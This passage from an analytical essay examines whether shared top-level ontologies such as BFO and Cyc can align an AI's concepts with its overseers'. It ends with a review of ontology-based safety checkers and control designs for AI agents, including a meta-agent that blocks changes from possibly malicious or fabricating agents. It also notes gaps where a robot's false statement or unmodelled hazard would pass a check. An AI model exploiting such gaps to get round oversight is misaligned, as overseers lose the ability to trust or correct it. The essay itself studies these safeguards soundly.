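The arithmetic is a fair comparison only if a mapping to the hub carries as much information as a direct mapping, which is doubtful when the hub is very general. Suppose two hospitals both file "fever" and "blood pressure" under quality. A program can then use the hub to work out that all four terms are qualities, but not which term in one hospital matches which term in the other. Someone still has to supply those matches, either directly or through a shared medical vocabulary below the top level. The hub argument is therefore strongest for shared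 domain ontologies, whereas premise 3 is about foundational ones.

It also assumes a single hub, but the standards bodies ISO and IEC haven't chosen one. Part 1 of their 21838 series sets requirements for any top-level ontology, Part 2 documents how BFO meets them, and another part covers DOLCE. Conformity therefore certifies only that an ontology meets these requirements. Two conforming ontologies can still disagree, and there may be few mappings between them. Bernabé, Keet and colleagues (2023) note in *A Method to Improve Alignments Between Domain and Foundational Ontologies* that a public repository holds only 17 correspondences between DOLCE and BFO, and that these are for an old version of BFO.

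Gambini (2024), in *Federal agencies adopt resource developed by UB ontologists*, reports that chief data officers in the US Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies agreed early that year to use BFO and the Common Core Ontologies as "baseline standards" for their formal ontology work. The Common Core Ontologies are eleven mid-level ontologies built under BFO that cover such things as events, artefacts, information and units of measurement. According to *Capabilities* (2024), BFO's other main users include developers of biomedical and industrial ontologies.

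Barry Smith, the philosopher who leads BFO's development, defended the decision with a story about the Airbus A380. According to Smith, engineers working on separate pieces of the fuselage represented holes in conflicting ways in their design software, so the wiring came out a few millimetres too short, and the correction cost $6 billion. The story is a good argument for agreeing on how to represent holes, but a weaker one for BFO. BFO classifies a hole as a site, a kind of immaterial continuant, and two engineers could agree on that classification and still cut their wires to different lengths.

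Adoption hasn't removed the need for mapping either. Bailey, Beverley and colleagues (2025), who include Smith and researchers from American and British defence bodies, write that some challenges still seem to require mappings between ontologies.

### Whether experts sort things the same way

A shared ontology works only if different people put the same term under the same class. Stevens, Lord and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes*. They invited 16 BFO contributors, who should have been very good at the task, and eight completed the survey. These eight rated their own expertise at 4.6 out of 5 on average.

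Each expert classified 46 things connected with travel, such as a bus driver, a hotel room and a flood plain. A short sentence showed the intended meaning of each one, such as "I like drinking a beer with my pizza." The expert then chose from a list of BFO's most specific classes and rated their confidence.

On average, 51 per cent of the experts chose the "correct" class. BFO has no answer key, so three of the study's four authors decided the correct classes beforehand. The figure therefore measures agreement with those three people, who may sometimes have been wrong. In one item, someone went clubbing every night because they liked many people dancing together. The three authors called clubbing a process aggregate, meaning a collection of processes, but seven of the eight experts called it a process.

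Two other figures don't depend on the authors' choices. On average 69 per cent of the experts picked the most popular class for an item. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.52. It is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always agree. The formula is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of pairs of answers that agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Stevens and colleagues don't report Pₑ, but it should be low with more than twenty classes to choose from. If it was between 5 and 10 per cent, two experts chose the same class about 54 to 57 per cent of the time. This is the figure that matters most for a hub, because it estimates how often two teams working separately would connect the same term to the same place.

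Agreement varied widely between items. All eight experts agreed with the authors on ten items, including that a person is an object, a tourist has a role, and drinking a beer is a process. Seven of the eight called warmth a quality. A hospital's "patient" and "surgery" resemble these items, so experts would probably do much better than 51 per cent on them. Nobody agreed with the authors on nine items, and seven of those involved regions of space or of space and time, which few ordinary vocabularies need. Many wrong answers were close to the authors' choice in the hierarchy, and when Stevens and colleagues gave partial credit for these, the average rose to 0.70.

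Other features of the study may have made the experts look worse than they are. They worked alone, though in a real project they could have discussed their answers. The hardest items came late in a long survey, and the experts used BFO 1.1, which included difficult classes that later versions dropped.

However, some of the hardest items resemble questions an overseer would ask. Half of the experts gave no usable answer for "situation" or for "why I had problems sleeping". A head nurse would want the same kind of explanation if she asked her robot why a patient had been awake all night.

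Bernabé and colleagues examined ten finished ontologies from a biomedical repository that were already connected to BFO, and found seven kinds of mistake. The Exercise Medicine Ontology classifies "exercise intervention" under "material entity", as if it were a physical object. Another ontology puts "author" there, confusing a person with a role the person plays. Race, device settings, disability and chronic conditions were all classified under "quality". Half of BFO's 34 classes had nothing directly under them, while 103 terms were under "material entity".

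An ontology of oral health puts "sign" and "symptom" directly under "entity", the class of everything. Bernabé and colleagues count this as an error, but it may reflect caution more than confusion. A seizure is a process and a raised temperature is a quality, so no single branch of BFO contains every medical sign. Their review of earlier literature found that builders often connect terms only to "continuant" or "occurrent", perhaps because they are afraid of getting anything more specific wrong. These categories are so broad that connecting a term to them adds very little information about it.

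To help ontology builders, Bernabé and colleagues improved a decision aid that asks the user a series of questions. The old version asked, "When does this entity have some portion of matter as a continuant part?" The new one asks whether the thing always has some matter as a part that persists in time, and gives examples. Two ontology developers tried the aid and found the new questions easier to understand. One then used the old version for an ontology of African wildlife, and the other used the new version for the same ontology. They agreed on only one of seven terms, "animal". "Habitat" came out as a role with the old version and as a three-dimensional region of space with the new one.

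Only one person used each version, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the questions and how much from the people. The test also counts a more specific answer as progress, which it may not be. In a second ontology, about software requirements, the new version moved "task" from process to the more specific class "history". A history in BFO is the sum of everything that happens to or within a particular thing, which a task surely isn't. The aid seems most useful for exposing terms that the builder hasn't thought through. Both developers hesitated over "distribution" because they couldn't tell whether it meant animals spreading out or the fact that they live in a certain region.

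### Why axioms don't settle what a term refers to

Better training could reduce these mistakes, but it can't close the gap that Guarino described between the axioms people write and the meanings they intend. A small hospital ontology shows how wide that gap can be:

1. Nothing is both a continuant and an occurrent.
2. Every surgery is an occurrent.
3. Every patient is a continuant.
4. Every surgery has some patient who participates in it.

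All four axioms are still true if we reinterpret their terms as being about numbers. Suppose "continuant" means an even number, "occurrent" means an odd number, "patient" means an even number above 10, "surgery" means an odd number above 10, and "participates in" means "is one greater than". Then the patient 12 participates in the surgery 11.

More axioms would rule out this reading, but not every unintended one. Given any interpretation that makes all the axioms true, we can replace each thing in it with a different thing, one for one, and adjust the relations to match. The axioms stay true because they constrain only the pattern that things form, and many collections of things can form the same pattern.

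Definitions inside the ontology don't solve the problem. Fabry, Barton and Ethier (2025), in *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units*, point out that each definition uses other terms, so a chain of definitions eventually either returns to where it started or reaches undefined terms. In BFO it reaches the top-level classes, which have only elucidations. Rabenberg and Ceusters, in *Fiat Surfaces in Basic Formal Ontology* (2024), report that for one group of BFO classes, those for boundaries that people draw, the axioms capture even the elucidations poorly. The Common Core Ontologies have few axioms by design. For example, no axiom connects a person with a weight, so that users who don't care about weight can leave it out.

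In practice, people know what an ontology's terms mean because its builders attach ordinary words to them. Many biomedical ontologies use codes such as OGMS_0000031 as their official terms, and add a label, a definition in English and some examples. Readers can still understand these differently. Fabry and colleagues mention "hospitalization", which some people take to include an emergency room stay and others don't. They propose marking which statements fix a term's meaning and which only report facts about the world. "A fever is a raised body temperature" would fix the meaning of "fever", while "infections often cause fevers" would report a fact. This would make disagreements easier to find, though the statements that fix meaning would still be written in words that readers could understand differently.

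This is a serious problem for premise 3. A robot that had only the axioms could interpret them as being about numbers and still satisfy them. If it could also read the label "patient" and the English definition correctly, it would already have something close to the nurse's concept, which it must have learned some other way. A written ontology can still sharpen a concept that both sides have, by settling whether the emergency room counts, but it doesn't give them matching concepts to begin with.

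### Whether the categories are found or chosen

BFO's builders hold that its terms refer to reality. *Ontological realism* (Smith and Ceusters, 2010) recommends treating the general terms of a scientific ontology as names for universals, which are repeatable kinds that exist in the world. An ontology should describe these kinds, not people's concepts of them. Two teams that describe the same reality should then end up with compatible ontologies.

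Under this rule, "known allergy" and "pneumonia diagnosed by inspection of sputum sample" don't qualify as universals, because they mix a disease with somebody's knowledge of it. "Non-smoker" doesn't qualify either, because there are no negative universals. The rule can prevent errors such as a care robot miscounting its patients' fractures because it treats "suspected fracture" as a kind of fracture.

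Gary Merrill, who works on ontologies himself, criticised the philosophy behind the method, denying that science needs universals and objecting to making builders accept a disputed metaphysical theory before they can write a vocabulary. In the same year, Michel Dumontier and Robert Hoehndorf criticised BFO's realism on practical scientific grounds. Scientists often have to discuss things that may not exist, such as a particle that a theory predicts but nobody has found, and a vocabulary limited to kinds with real instances makes that difficult. Fabry and colleagues raise a similar point about a future crewed mission to Mars. Plans often refer to such things, and an AI's overseer will often want to ask about a harm that hasn't happened.

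Smith and Ceusters replied that their realism is a method, not a doctrine. They ask builders to assume that each term refers to a universal, while recognizing that this may be false for any given term. In their view, people who don't believe in universals can take talk of them as talk about scientists' beliefs or language and still get the full practical benefit. They compare the approach to the International System of Units, which also works because everyone accepts the same constraints in advance.

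The reply is a good defence of BFO as a tool, but it weakens any claim that an AI must use BFO's categories because the world is really divided that way. People adopted the metre because having one unit of length was convenient, and the yard would have worked as well. If a top-level ontology's authority also comes from convenience, other conventions could replace it, and so could a reliable way to convert between them.

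### The objection from quantum physics

An ontology for all of science should have a place for the electron, but DeBellis argues in *Foundational Limits* (2025) that BFO has none. A continuant in BFO keeps its identity through time, but electrons are indistinguishable, and it is often meaningless to ask which of two entangled electrons is which. A continuant also has definite properties whether or not anyone measures them, while an electron has no definite position before a measurement. DeBellis concludes that no single upper ontology can serve all of science, because the sciences use incompatible models.

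DeBellis goes too far in taking Bell's theorem, a result about measurements on entangled particles, to show that classical logic fails. Physicists prove the theorem with ordinary logic, and it rules out any theory in which particles carry all their measurement results with them and nothing influences anything else faster than light. The narrower point about identity is harder to dismiss, because BFO's notion of a continuant depends on identity.

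Smith has responded by limiting what BFO is for. In a talk abstract posted by Baclawski (2025) in *Barry Smith at the Ontology Summit 2025*, he equates BFO's perspective with that of common sense and says that modern physics has given us measurements without any knowledge of the ontology of what we measure. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *A Husserlian ontology of the science of physics*, go further and concede that BFO can't cover physics as it stands, because it has no place for mathematical entities such as π or for the spaces in which physicists describe quantum states. They write that BFO's claim to be a top-level ontology "needs careful scrutiny".

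Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a 1967 experiment with two lasers. The experimenters dimmed the beams until there was very probably only one photon in the apparatus at a time. An interference pattern still appeared, and its equation needs a contribution from both lasers, so the detected photon has no path that anyone can trace back to one of them. Landgrebe and Smith propose a separate ontology of the *science* of physics, which describes the systems physicists select, the magnitudes they measure and the models they build. In this scheme a photon is a "bound ideality", something abstract that physicists attach to measurement results by convention, rather than an instance of a universal.

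The new scheme doesn't clearly solve the puzzle. Landgrebe and Smith write in one place that a photon isn't a real entity, and in another that the photon from the two lasers is real because we can measure it. In 2010 Smith and Ceusters listed "electron" and "boson" among the terms that unproblematically name universals, and the 2021 standard still gives the electron as an example, but by 2026 Landgrebe and Smith no longer gave quantum particles that status. BFO's builders have always said that ontologies are fallible and will need correction, so this change is consistent with their position. But the same kind of revision caused the diamond maximizer to fail, because its programmers had fixed the meaning of "carbon" too early.

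The concession matters little for the nursing home, because patients, fevers and surgeries belong to the common-sense world, where BFO works best, and an overseer will nearly always ask about that world. But if the robot predicts pressure sores best with quantities that have no place in the common-sense picture, as physicists do when they predict particles, it would still have to translate between those quantities and BFO's categories, even though BFO could describe what the nurse is asking about.

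## What Cyc's builders learned about a single set of categories

BFO and SUMO supply general categories and leave most everyday knowledge to others. Cyc's builders tried to write down both the categories and the everyday knowledge. Douglas Lenat left a professorship at Stanford to start the project in 1984 and worked on it until his death in 2023. His team began with a design close to premise 3, one body of knowledge written in one set of categories, and changed it repeatedly when parts of it didn't work.

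### Why Lenat began by hand

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes the system as an expert system (a program that applies hand-written rules) for all everyday objects and actions. One of its rules is that you have to be awake to eat. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave out such facts because every reader already knows them.

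Lenat wanted machines to learn most of what they knew by reading, but he didn't think they could start that way. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat argued that word statistics can't settle such cases, and that a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators. A program would therefore need common sense to read, but it was supposed to acquire common sense by reading. Lenat's solution was to write roughly a million axioms by hand. He expected the system to begin collecting the rest for itself in the mid-1990s.

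Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain how Cyc's ontologists wrote its rules. They looked for places where an author had relied on the reader's common sense. If someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" means the horse's, whereas with "its roof" it would mean the barn's. The ontologist would write down that horses have heads and barns don't, then look for the most general version that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads".

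General categories saved Cyc's builders a great deal of work. They told Cyc to assume that two groups in the biological classification share no members unless one group includes the other. For 10,000 kinds of living thing, that one rule covers about 50 million pairs.

### From one pool of facts to many contexts

At first the team stripped the assertions of as much context as possible and put them all in one large pool, where even simple facts could conflict. One of Cyc's assertions was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. In total darkness, however, you cannot see anything. If both statements hold without restriction, they contradict each other, and in ordinary logic a program can prove any statement from a contradiction.

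Lenat's solution was to place every assertion in one or more explicit contexts, also called microtheories. A context groups assertions that rest on the same assumptions. The assertion about noses belongs to a context that assumes adequate light and people who are more or less healthy and sighted. The assertion about seeing nothing belongs to a context of total darkness.

A program reasoning about a dark room can still import the assertion about noses, but it has to bring along any assumption that the two contexts don't share. Let L stand for "there is adequate light" and N for "you can usually see people's noses". If both contexts assume that the people are sighted, only L has to come along, and the imported assertion is

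L → N.

The dark context also contains ¬L, so the condition is never met. The program can't conclude N, and the contradiction disappears. In a context where someone has lit a lamp, L is true and N follows again.

This works only if somebody has written L down. Lenat and Marcus accept that the vast majority of the details shared by assertions in a context will never be stated. In the nursing home, "a patient who doesn't complain is comfortable" may be a good rule on a ward where everyone can speak. If nobody recorded that the rule assumes patients can speak, a robot could apply it to a patient who lost her speech after a stroke and conclude that she is comfortable.

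Contexts also changed how the team handled disagreements. When a new assertion conflicted with an old one, a software tool alerted the ontologist, who worked out the contexts in which each was true, such as different years. Lenat and Marcus say that finding such a conflict was usually a good thing. Contexts also let the program handle fiction. It can name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and answer that there are none in its real-world context.

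The team also gave up a common scale of certainty. Each assertion originally had a number, such as 0.99982, although its author knew only that the probability was high. Any two numbers can be compared, so Cyc would rank one person's guess about noses against another's about weddings. Lenat concluded that this becomes unmanageable when dozens of people are making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc now treats most assertions as true by default, and its builders can add that one is less likely than another.

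To answer a question, Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer, then applies further rules about which arguments to prefer. Suppose most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, there is an argument for each language, and Cyc chooses Basque because the argument for it is more specific. People who share every category can still disagree about how likely things are, but this scheme requires them to agree only on particular comparisons.

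The most important change for foundational ontologies was that Lenat's team stopped looking for a single theory each of time, space, causation and substances. For each subject, the team wrote several smaller theories that together cover the common cases, and gave each theory its own context. Cyc has several models of time, for instance. Niles and Pease had to choose between rival accounts of objects and processes when they built SUMO, but builders who use Lenat's approach can keep more than one, as long as the program can determine which to use.

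Lenat and Marcus write that the Cyc team fell into a "trap" when it assumed there would be just one representation for knowledge. CycL, the formal language the ontologists wrote in, could express nearly anything people say, but reasoning in it was extremely slow. So the team added specialised reasoners, many of which use their own copies of the knowledge in their own formats. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023. One of them works out chains of locations beforehand, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in a single step.

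Cyc kept a general theorem prover as a last resort until the team noticed that more than a million queries in a row had timed out when they reached it. They switched it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Gruber had pointed out that agents can communicate through an ontology without using its terms internally. Cyc, a system built entirely around explicit categories, ended up working much like this.

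### What the contexts still had in common

Cyc's contexts draw on a common vocabulary. "Nose" and "see" mean the same thing in the contexts for light and dark, although different assertions are true in each. Many contexts inherit assertions from more general ones. For example, the context for Canadian professional hockey is a special case of those for Canadian sports and for hockey. Rules that Lenat calls articulation axioms map between contexts. He compares this structure to a suit of armour, which has small, rigid plates but can bend at the joints.

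Cyc's builders gave up consistency across the whole system. According to Liu's 2025 critical history, *Cyc*, Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had already argued in 1991 that large systems need only local consistency and that global consistency is probably impossible. Cyc's categories were therefore fixed, but each context was consistent only within itself, so the builders needed mappings to carry conclusions between contexts. These are easier to write than mappings between independently built ontologies, because Cyc's contexts already use the same terms.

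Allowing contradictions between contexts also makes some errors harder to detect. In a single consistent ontology, software could catch the mismatch between the nursing home's patients, who are people, and the manufacturer's, which are records. If each side's assertions are in a separate context, "patients have body weight" can be true in one and false in the other, and a program may not report a problem. It would detect the error only if both contexts inherited from a more general one that included the assertion that patients are people. So people who split a knowledge base into contexts still have to decide which assertions everyone must accept.

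Lenat came to think that the most general categories mattered less than he had expected. In a passage that Liu quotes, he recalled that his team had wasted time trying to get the top of Cyc's hierarchy right. Then, at a conference in Tokyo in 1986, they saw a Japanese project that first divided things into those with souls, including large trees, and those without, including small trees. The Japanese system could still represent that trees need water and sunlight, but its builders had to write the rule twice. Lenat concluded that a poor choice of top categories makes a knowledge base longer but not useless.

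That supports the claim that good general categories save effort, which is weaker than premise 3. It doesn't show that any set of categories will work when two parties have to understand each other. A nurse who asked the Japanese system about "trees" might get an answer about only the large ones, but mapping her word to both of the system's categories could solve that problem.

Cyc's builders also added to their vocabulary as they needed it, rather than fixing their categories in advance. They replaced the original language because it was awkward for statements such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize". Lenat advised builders of large AI systems to be willing to make even fundamental changes. An AI and its overseers would presumably find it harder than a single team did to settle everything in advance.

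Lenat and Marcus expect the same of ethics. They want a trustworthy AI to follow core principles, such as not lying and not causing harm, but they doubt that people will ever agree on the full list. They propose many ethical contexts, each inheriting from more general ones and adding its own revisions. Two nursing homes could then give the robot different rules about when a refusal outweighs the risk of pressure sores. They think everyone an AI affects should always be able to inspect its current ethics. The head nurse would need this to know which home's rules the robot was following.

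### Size, cost and uses

The figures below come from Lenat for 1995, from Liu for 2001–02, and from Liu and from Lenat and Marcus for 2022–23.

| Date | Assertions | Named contexts | Total effort or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 1 million | Hundreds | 100 person-years |
| 2001–02 | About 1.5 million | Not given | $60 million |
| 2022–23 | About 30 million | About 10,000 | 2,000 person-years, $200 million |

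Dividing the second column by the third gives a few thousand assertions per context in both 1995 and 2023. This average is crude because contexts vary enormously in size, but it suggests that Cyc's contexts multiplied about as fast as its assertions, rather than merging as the team learned more.

Liu reports that the American military had paid $25 million of the $60 million spent on Cyc by 2002. One government project was a database of more than 2,000 terrorists and 6,500 attacks, which analysts could query in a restricted form of English. The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to turn doctors' questions about heart surgery into database queries.

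Some uses of Cyc depended on everyday knowledge. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the company selling Cyc described a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc inferred that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other. A bank's database would probably not contain a rule for making that inference. But Liu finds that all the known commercial uses involve standard methods for expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, and sees no evidence that common sense gave Cyc an advantage over its competitors.

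### Why Cyc fell short

Liu concludes that the project failed by its own original aim, which was for Cyc to start learning for itself once people had written enough by hand. Lenat was still hopeful about this in 1995, and by 2016 he described the knowledge base as more or less done, but Cyc never began to teach itself. Its owner, Cycorp, also did not show how it performed on public benchmarks. Even admirers found the system hard to judge. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it "a magnificent experiment" but admits he never managed to use it.

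This verdict seems right about Cyc as a route to general intelligence. It is weaker evidence against shared categories, because a nursing home only needs its ontology to help the robot and the nurse understand each other about patients, which is a much smaller job than reading books or making discoveries.

Lenat and Marcus think Cyc, unlike language models, can show every step of an argument and the source of every fact it used. If asked why someone is smiling as she watches her daughter's first steps, Cyc can answer that people love their children, that a loved one's achievement makes people happy, and that happy people smile. A head nurse would like the robot to explain the forced turn in this way.

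A complete explanation can still be wrong, because most of Cyc's premises are true only by default. Lenat and Marcus say Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step relied on a different premise that was right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, all hundred would be right only 37 per cent of the time. The real figure may be much higher, because many steps are pure logic and Cyc looks for counterarguments. The nurse could at least see which premise to question.

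Only part of the Cyc builders' criticism of language models has held up. In 2023 they called the models untrustworthy, unstable and brittle, citing references that models had invented and a chatbot that couldn't say whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*. They also wrote that the models mostly remember and repeat instead of understanding and inferring. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) holds that the models remain untrustworthy, unstable and brittle. The criticism about inference no longer holds, because by late 2026 language models were proving mathematical results that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software had confirmed some of those proofs step by step.

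Lenat and Marcus proposed joining a language model to a formal system that could catch its mistakes, and this has worked for machine-checked proofs. But a proof checker works with the exact definitions mathematicians have, and nobody has an exact definition of a frightened patient. Lenat and Marcus's point about sources has held up better, because a language model still can't list every piece of knowledge behind an answer and say where each came from.

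Language models also undermine Lenat's original reason for writing common sense by hand. They routinely work out who "they" refers to in sentences like the one about the police, and they learned this from text, without a million starting axioms. So a system can acquire a good deal of everyday human knowledge before anyone gives it a fixed set of categories.

Cyc's categories may still have been sound, and the mistake may have been writing everything by hand. Lenat's own figures from the Cleveland Clinic project offer some support for this. According to Liu, Lenat claimed that the project needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the system. If that is accurate, a common vocabulary let the team reuse much of its earlier work.

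But the work of writing knowledge by hand is hard to separate from the work of keeping categories shared. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work lost coherence. A 2010 study of ResearchCyc, a version for academics, found contexts nested up to 50 levels deep. Choosing the right context could easily take a trained ontologist several minutes.

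Lenat and Marcus suggested that language models could take over writing Cyc's entries by translating English into CycL. When the team tried this with GPT-3, an early model, the result looked plausible at first. But in a question about whether someone had touched a blue object on a certain date, the translation treated the date, rather than the person, as what did the touching. Later models should make fewer such mistakes. Liu suspects, though, that much of what people express in sentences can't be put into a formal language like CycL at all. If Cyc still couldn't learn from ordinary text even with good translators, that would be evidence for Liu's view and against the idea that Cyc only needed more people to write entries.

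## Safety rules written in a hand-built ontology

An ontology that only has to hold safety rules can be much smaller than Cyc, whose builders wanted it to hold most of what people know. An AI system proposes an action, and a separate program, the checker, tests the proposal against human-readable rules before it is carried out. The test doesn't depend on how the AI arrived at its proposal. This is the strongest current case for fixed categories, because a person can trace every verdict back to an explicit rule.

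### A kitchen robot that has to pass a check

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a checker, built for a simulated household robot. A language model reads an instruction, such as "heat some soup", and writes a plan in short steps. The checker has 114 axioms in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard logical language for ontologies, with BFO as the top-level ontology. It also has a list of facts about the kitchen, such as where the pot is.

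The checker simulates the plan. After each step it updates the facts, for example by recording that the pot is now inside the microwave. A reasoner, which is a program that derives logical consequences, then looks for anything that fits the definition of an unsafe state. In simplified form, two of the axioms are:

- Pot(x) → Metal(x)
- Microwave(m) ∧ On(m) ∧ Contains(m, x) ∧ Metal(x) → UnsafeMicrowaveUse(m)

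In an example from Wu and colleagues, the first six steps of a seven-step plan pass. The seventh turns the microwave on, and the reasoner infers that the pot is metal and the microwave is therefore unsafe. The checker returns the step number, the rule and the few facts that triggered it. Language models can be unreliable at reading raw logical output, so the system translates this report into English. The model then pours the soup into a glass bowl. If an important fact is unknown, such as what a spray bottle contains, the checker asks the user.

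Most of the rules came from about 40 safety documents. A language model drafted 124 candidate rules from them and cited the source sentences for each. Three experts spent two days reviewing the candidates and kept 92, of which 63 needed no changes. The 22 rules from outside these documents describe basic actions and common-sense hazards that such documents rarely mention.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 210 kitchen tasks, some of them unsafe, with Google's Gemini 2.5 as the planner. The results are percentages.

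| Arrangement | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9 | 56.8 | 16.5 |
| Planner with a second model as critic | 7.6 | 57.3 | 18.9 |
| Planner with all the rules in its prompt, in English | 0.9 | 70.5 | 21.4 |
| Checker that rejects plans without explanation | 0.0 | 63.4 | 33.0 |
| Checker with only the rules from documents | 11.0 | 57.8 | 15.5 |
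| Checker with only the hand-written rules | 1.0 | 70.4 | 23.7 |
| Full system | 0.0 | 77.3 | 20.2 |

The full system produced no hazardous plans and completed the most tasks. Its explanations clearly helped, because the planner abandoned a third of the safe tasks when the checker rejected plans without explaining why. But an English list of the same rules was nearly as safe, with hazardous plans at a rate of 0.9 per cent, or about two plans if the rate covers all 210 tasks.

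The results also show how much the meaning of "verified" depends on the rules. With only the rules from documents, the same checker let through almost as many hazards as the planner produced alone. When a weaker model did the planning, even the full system had a hazard rate of 1.3 per cent, so some hazards probably fell outside the complete set of rules too. Wu and colleagues point out that, without a suitable axiom, the checker would not flag putting a cat in a microwave as unsafe. They also corrected some of the benchmark's safety labels, so the zero hazard rate may partly reflect agreement between their rules and their labels.

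They chose BFO because its split between continuants and occurrents suits a robot that acts on objects, and because it is small enough to check for consistency, which they think would be very hard with SUMO. They chose it over Cyc because Cyc comes with a huge stock of knowledge and they wanted only a framework. They chose it over DOLCE because DOLCE describes how people think and talk, and they wanted rules about objective properties, such as whether a pot conducts electricity.

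These reasons make sense for a kitchen, though a nursing home might prefer DOLCE for the same reason it was rejected here. None of the tests replaced BFO with another top level or removed it, so the results don't show that BFO made the robot safer. The rules that stopped the hazards were about metal, heat and bleach. The planner didn't have to adopt BFO's categories, since it wrote its plans in ordinary action words and read the reports in English.

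### Agents that propose and a program that decides

In an office, the dangerous step is often a change to a record. Sterling (2026) designs a system for such cases in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*. A human expert first describes the field in BFO's terms, listing its main objects, the processes they go through and the policies that apply. A language model then uses this ontology to derive a set of roles, each with access only to the data it needs, and a set of invariants, which are conditions that must always be true.

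Agents fill the roles, but they can't change any records themselves. They send proposed changes to a central program, the meta-agent, which has access to all the data. It works out what the records would be after each change and accepts the change only if every invariant would still be true. Otherwise it rejects the change or passes it to a person. It writes each decision to a log that nobody can edit.

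One of Sterling's examples is about whether an Arizona health programme will pay for a drug test. A patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days may have three detailed tests in 90 days. His first, on 23 March, is negative. On 26 March a quick screening test detects opioids, and his clinic orders a detailed test to confirm the result. A billing agent with old data would approve it as the second of three. But the positive screening has moved him to a stricter tier, which allows only one detailed test every seven days, so the programme won't pay. The meta-agent can catch the error because it has the billing, laboratory and clinical records together.

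Sterling proves that if the records satisfy the invariants at the start, they satisfy them in every later state the agents can reach. The proof is by induction. Only the meta-agent can change the state, and it moves from state s to state s′ only if s′ satisfies every invariant. This holds even if an agent is malicious or makes things up.

The proof needs a list of data fields, a list of possible actions, the invariants and a rule for updating the data, and someone could write all of these without BFO or any other foundational ontology. BFO is meant to help the expert think of the right fields and rules. Sterling has used the method in seven domains and found it useful, which is encouraging but doesn't show that another top-level ontology would have done worse.

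Sterling excludes badly written invariants from the guarantee, because the system will enforce a wrong rule as strictly as a right one. Human supervisors can also approve changes that break an invariant, although the log will record the approval. An overseer should have that power, but it means the guarantee covers only what the agents do.

### Whether the ontology or its contents do the work

Another way to use an ontology is to put it in the model's instructions. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) tested this on 50 business tasks from five industries, two of them in Vietnam. Three language models did every task three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. Depending on the condition, the model received no background information, eight paragraphs of plain text, a structured ontology of roles, terms and procedures,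 or the ontology plus a program that graded the answer without changing it.

Claude Sonnet 4, the main model, averaged 0.58 with no background, 0.83 with plain text and 0.77 with the ontology. The difference between text and ontology was not statistically significant on any of the four measures. The text came from the same documents as the ontology, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the facts rather than their arrangement. The ontology did significantly better than text in one comparison, of how well a smaller model, Gemma 4, kept to its assigned role.

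The scores warrant some caution. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4 graded the responses against reference answers drawn from the ontology documents. One measure was whether the figures in a response fell within the ranges listed in the ontology, so a model that had never seen those ranges would do badly.

The ontology raised scores most where the models had the least prior knowledge. Scores rose by 0.28 and 0.29 in the two Vietnamese industries, but by an average of only 0.12 in the other three. The ontology lowered scores for some well-known terms, for example from 0.81 to 0.50 for the insurance term "combined ratio". If this pattern extends to everyday language, a written ontology would be more useful for giving a care robot the home's own procedures than for defining "harm", which its training text already covers extensively.

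Tuan and Sanyal have also proposed, but not built, a checker for the model's answers. It would accept an answer a, given an ontology O, on the condition

valid(a, O) ⇔ O does not entail ¬a.

An answer passes unless it contradicts the ontology. This test is weak on subjects the ontology barely covers. If the nursing home's ontology has no axioms about distress, the robot's statement "I did not distress the patient" will pass even if it is false.

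A companion paper, *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), proposes using one ontology to instruct an agent, generate its test cases and grade its answers. The current version still produces the tests using templates and manual selection. Sharing one ontology saves work, but an error in it could go unnoticed, because the agent would learn the error and the grader would mark answers containing it as correct.

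### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general form of this approach. A guaranteed safe system has three components: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The evidence has to be quantitative, such as a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system will break the specification.

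Wu and colleagues' kitchen has a simple version of each component. The facts and the simulated effects of actions are the world model, the definitions of unsafe states are the specification, and the reasoner is the verifier. Under the full definition, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution. The kitchen model falls short of this because it leaves out friction and other continuous physics, so it can't predict that a wet glass will slip.

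Of the three components, verification has probably advanced most since 2024, thanks to machine-checked proofs. But a proof can show only that a plan is safe according to a model of the nursing home, not that the model matches the building and the people in it, or that the specification captures what the staff meant.

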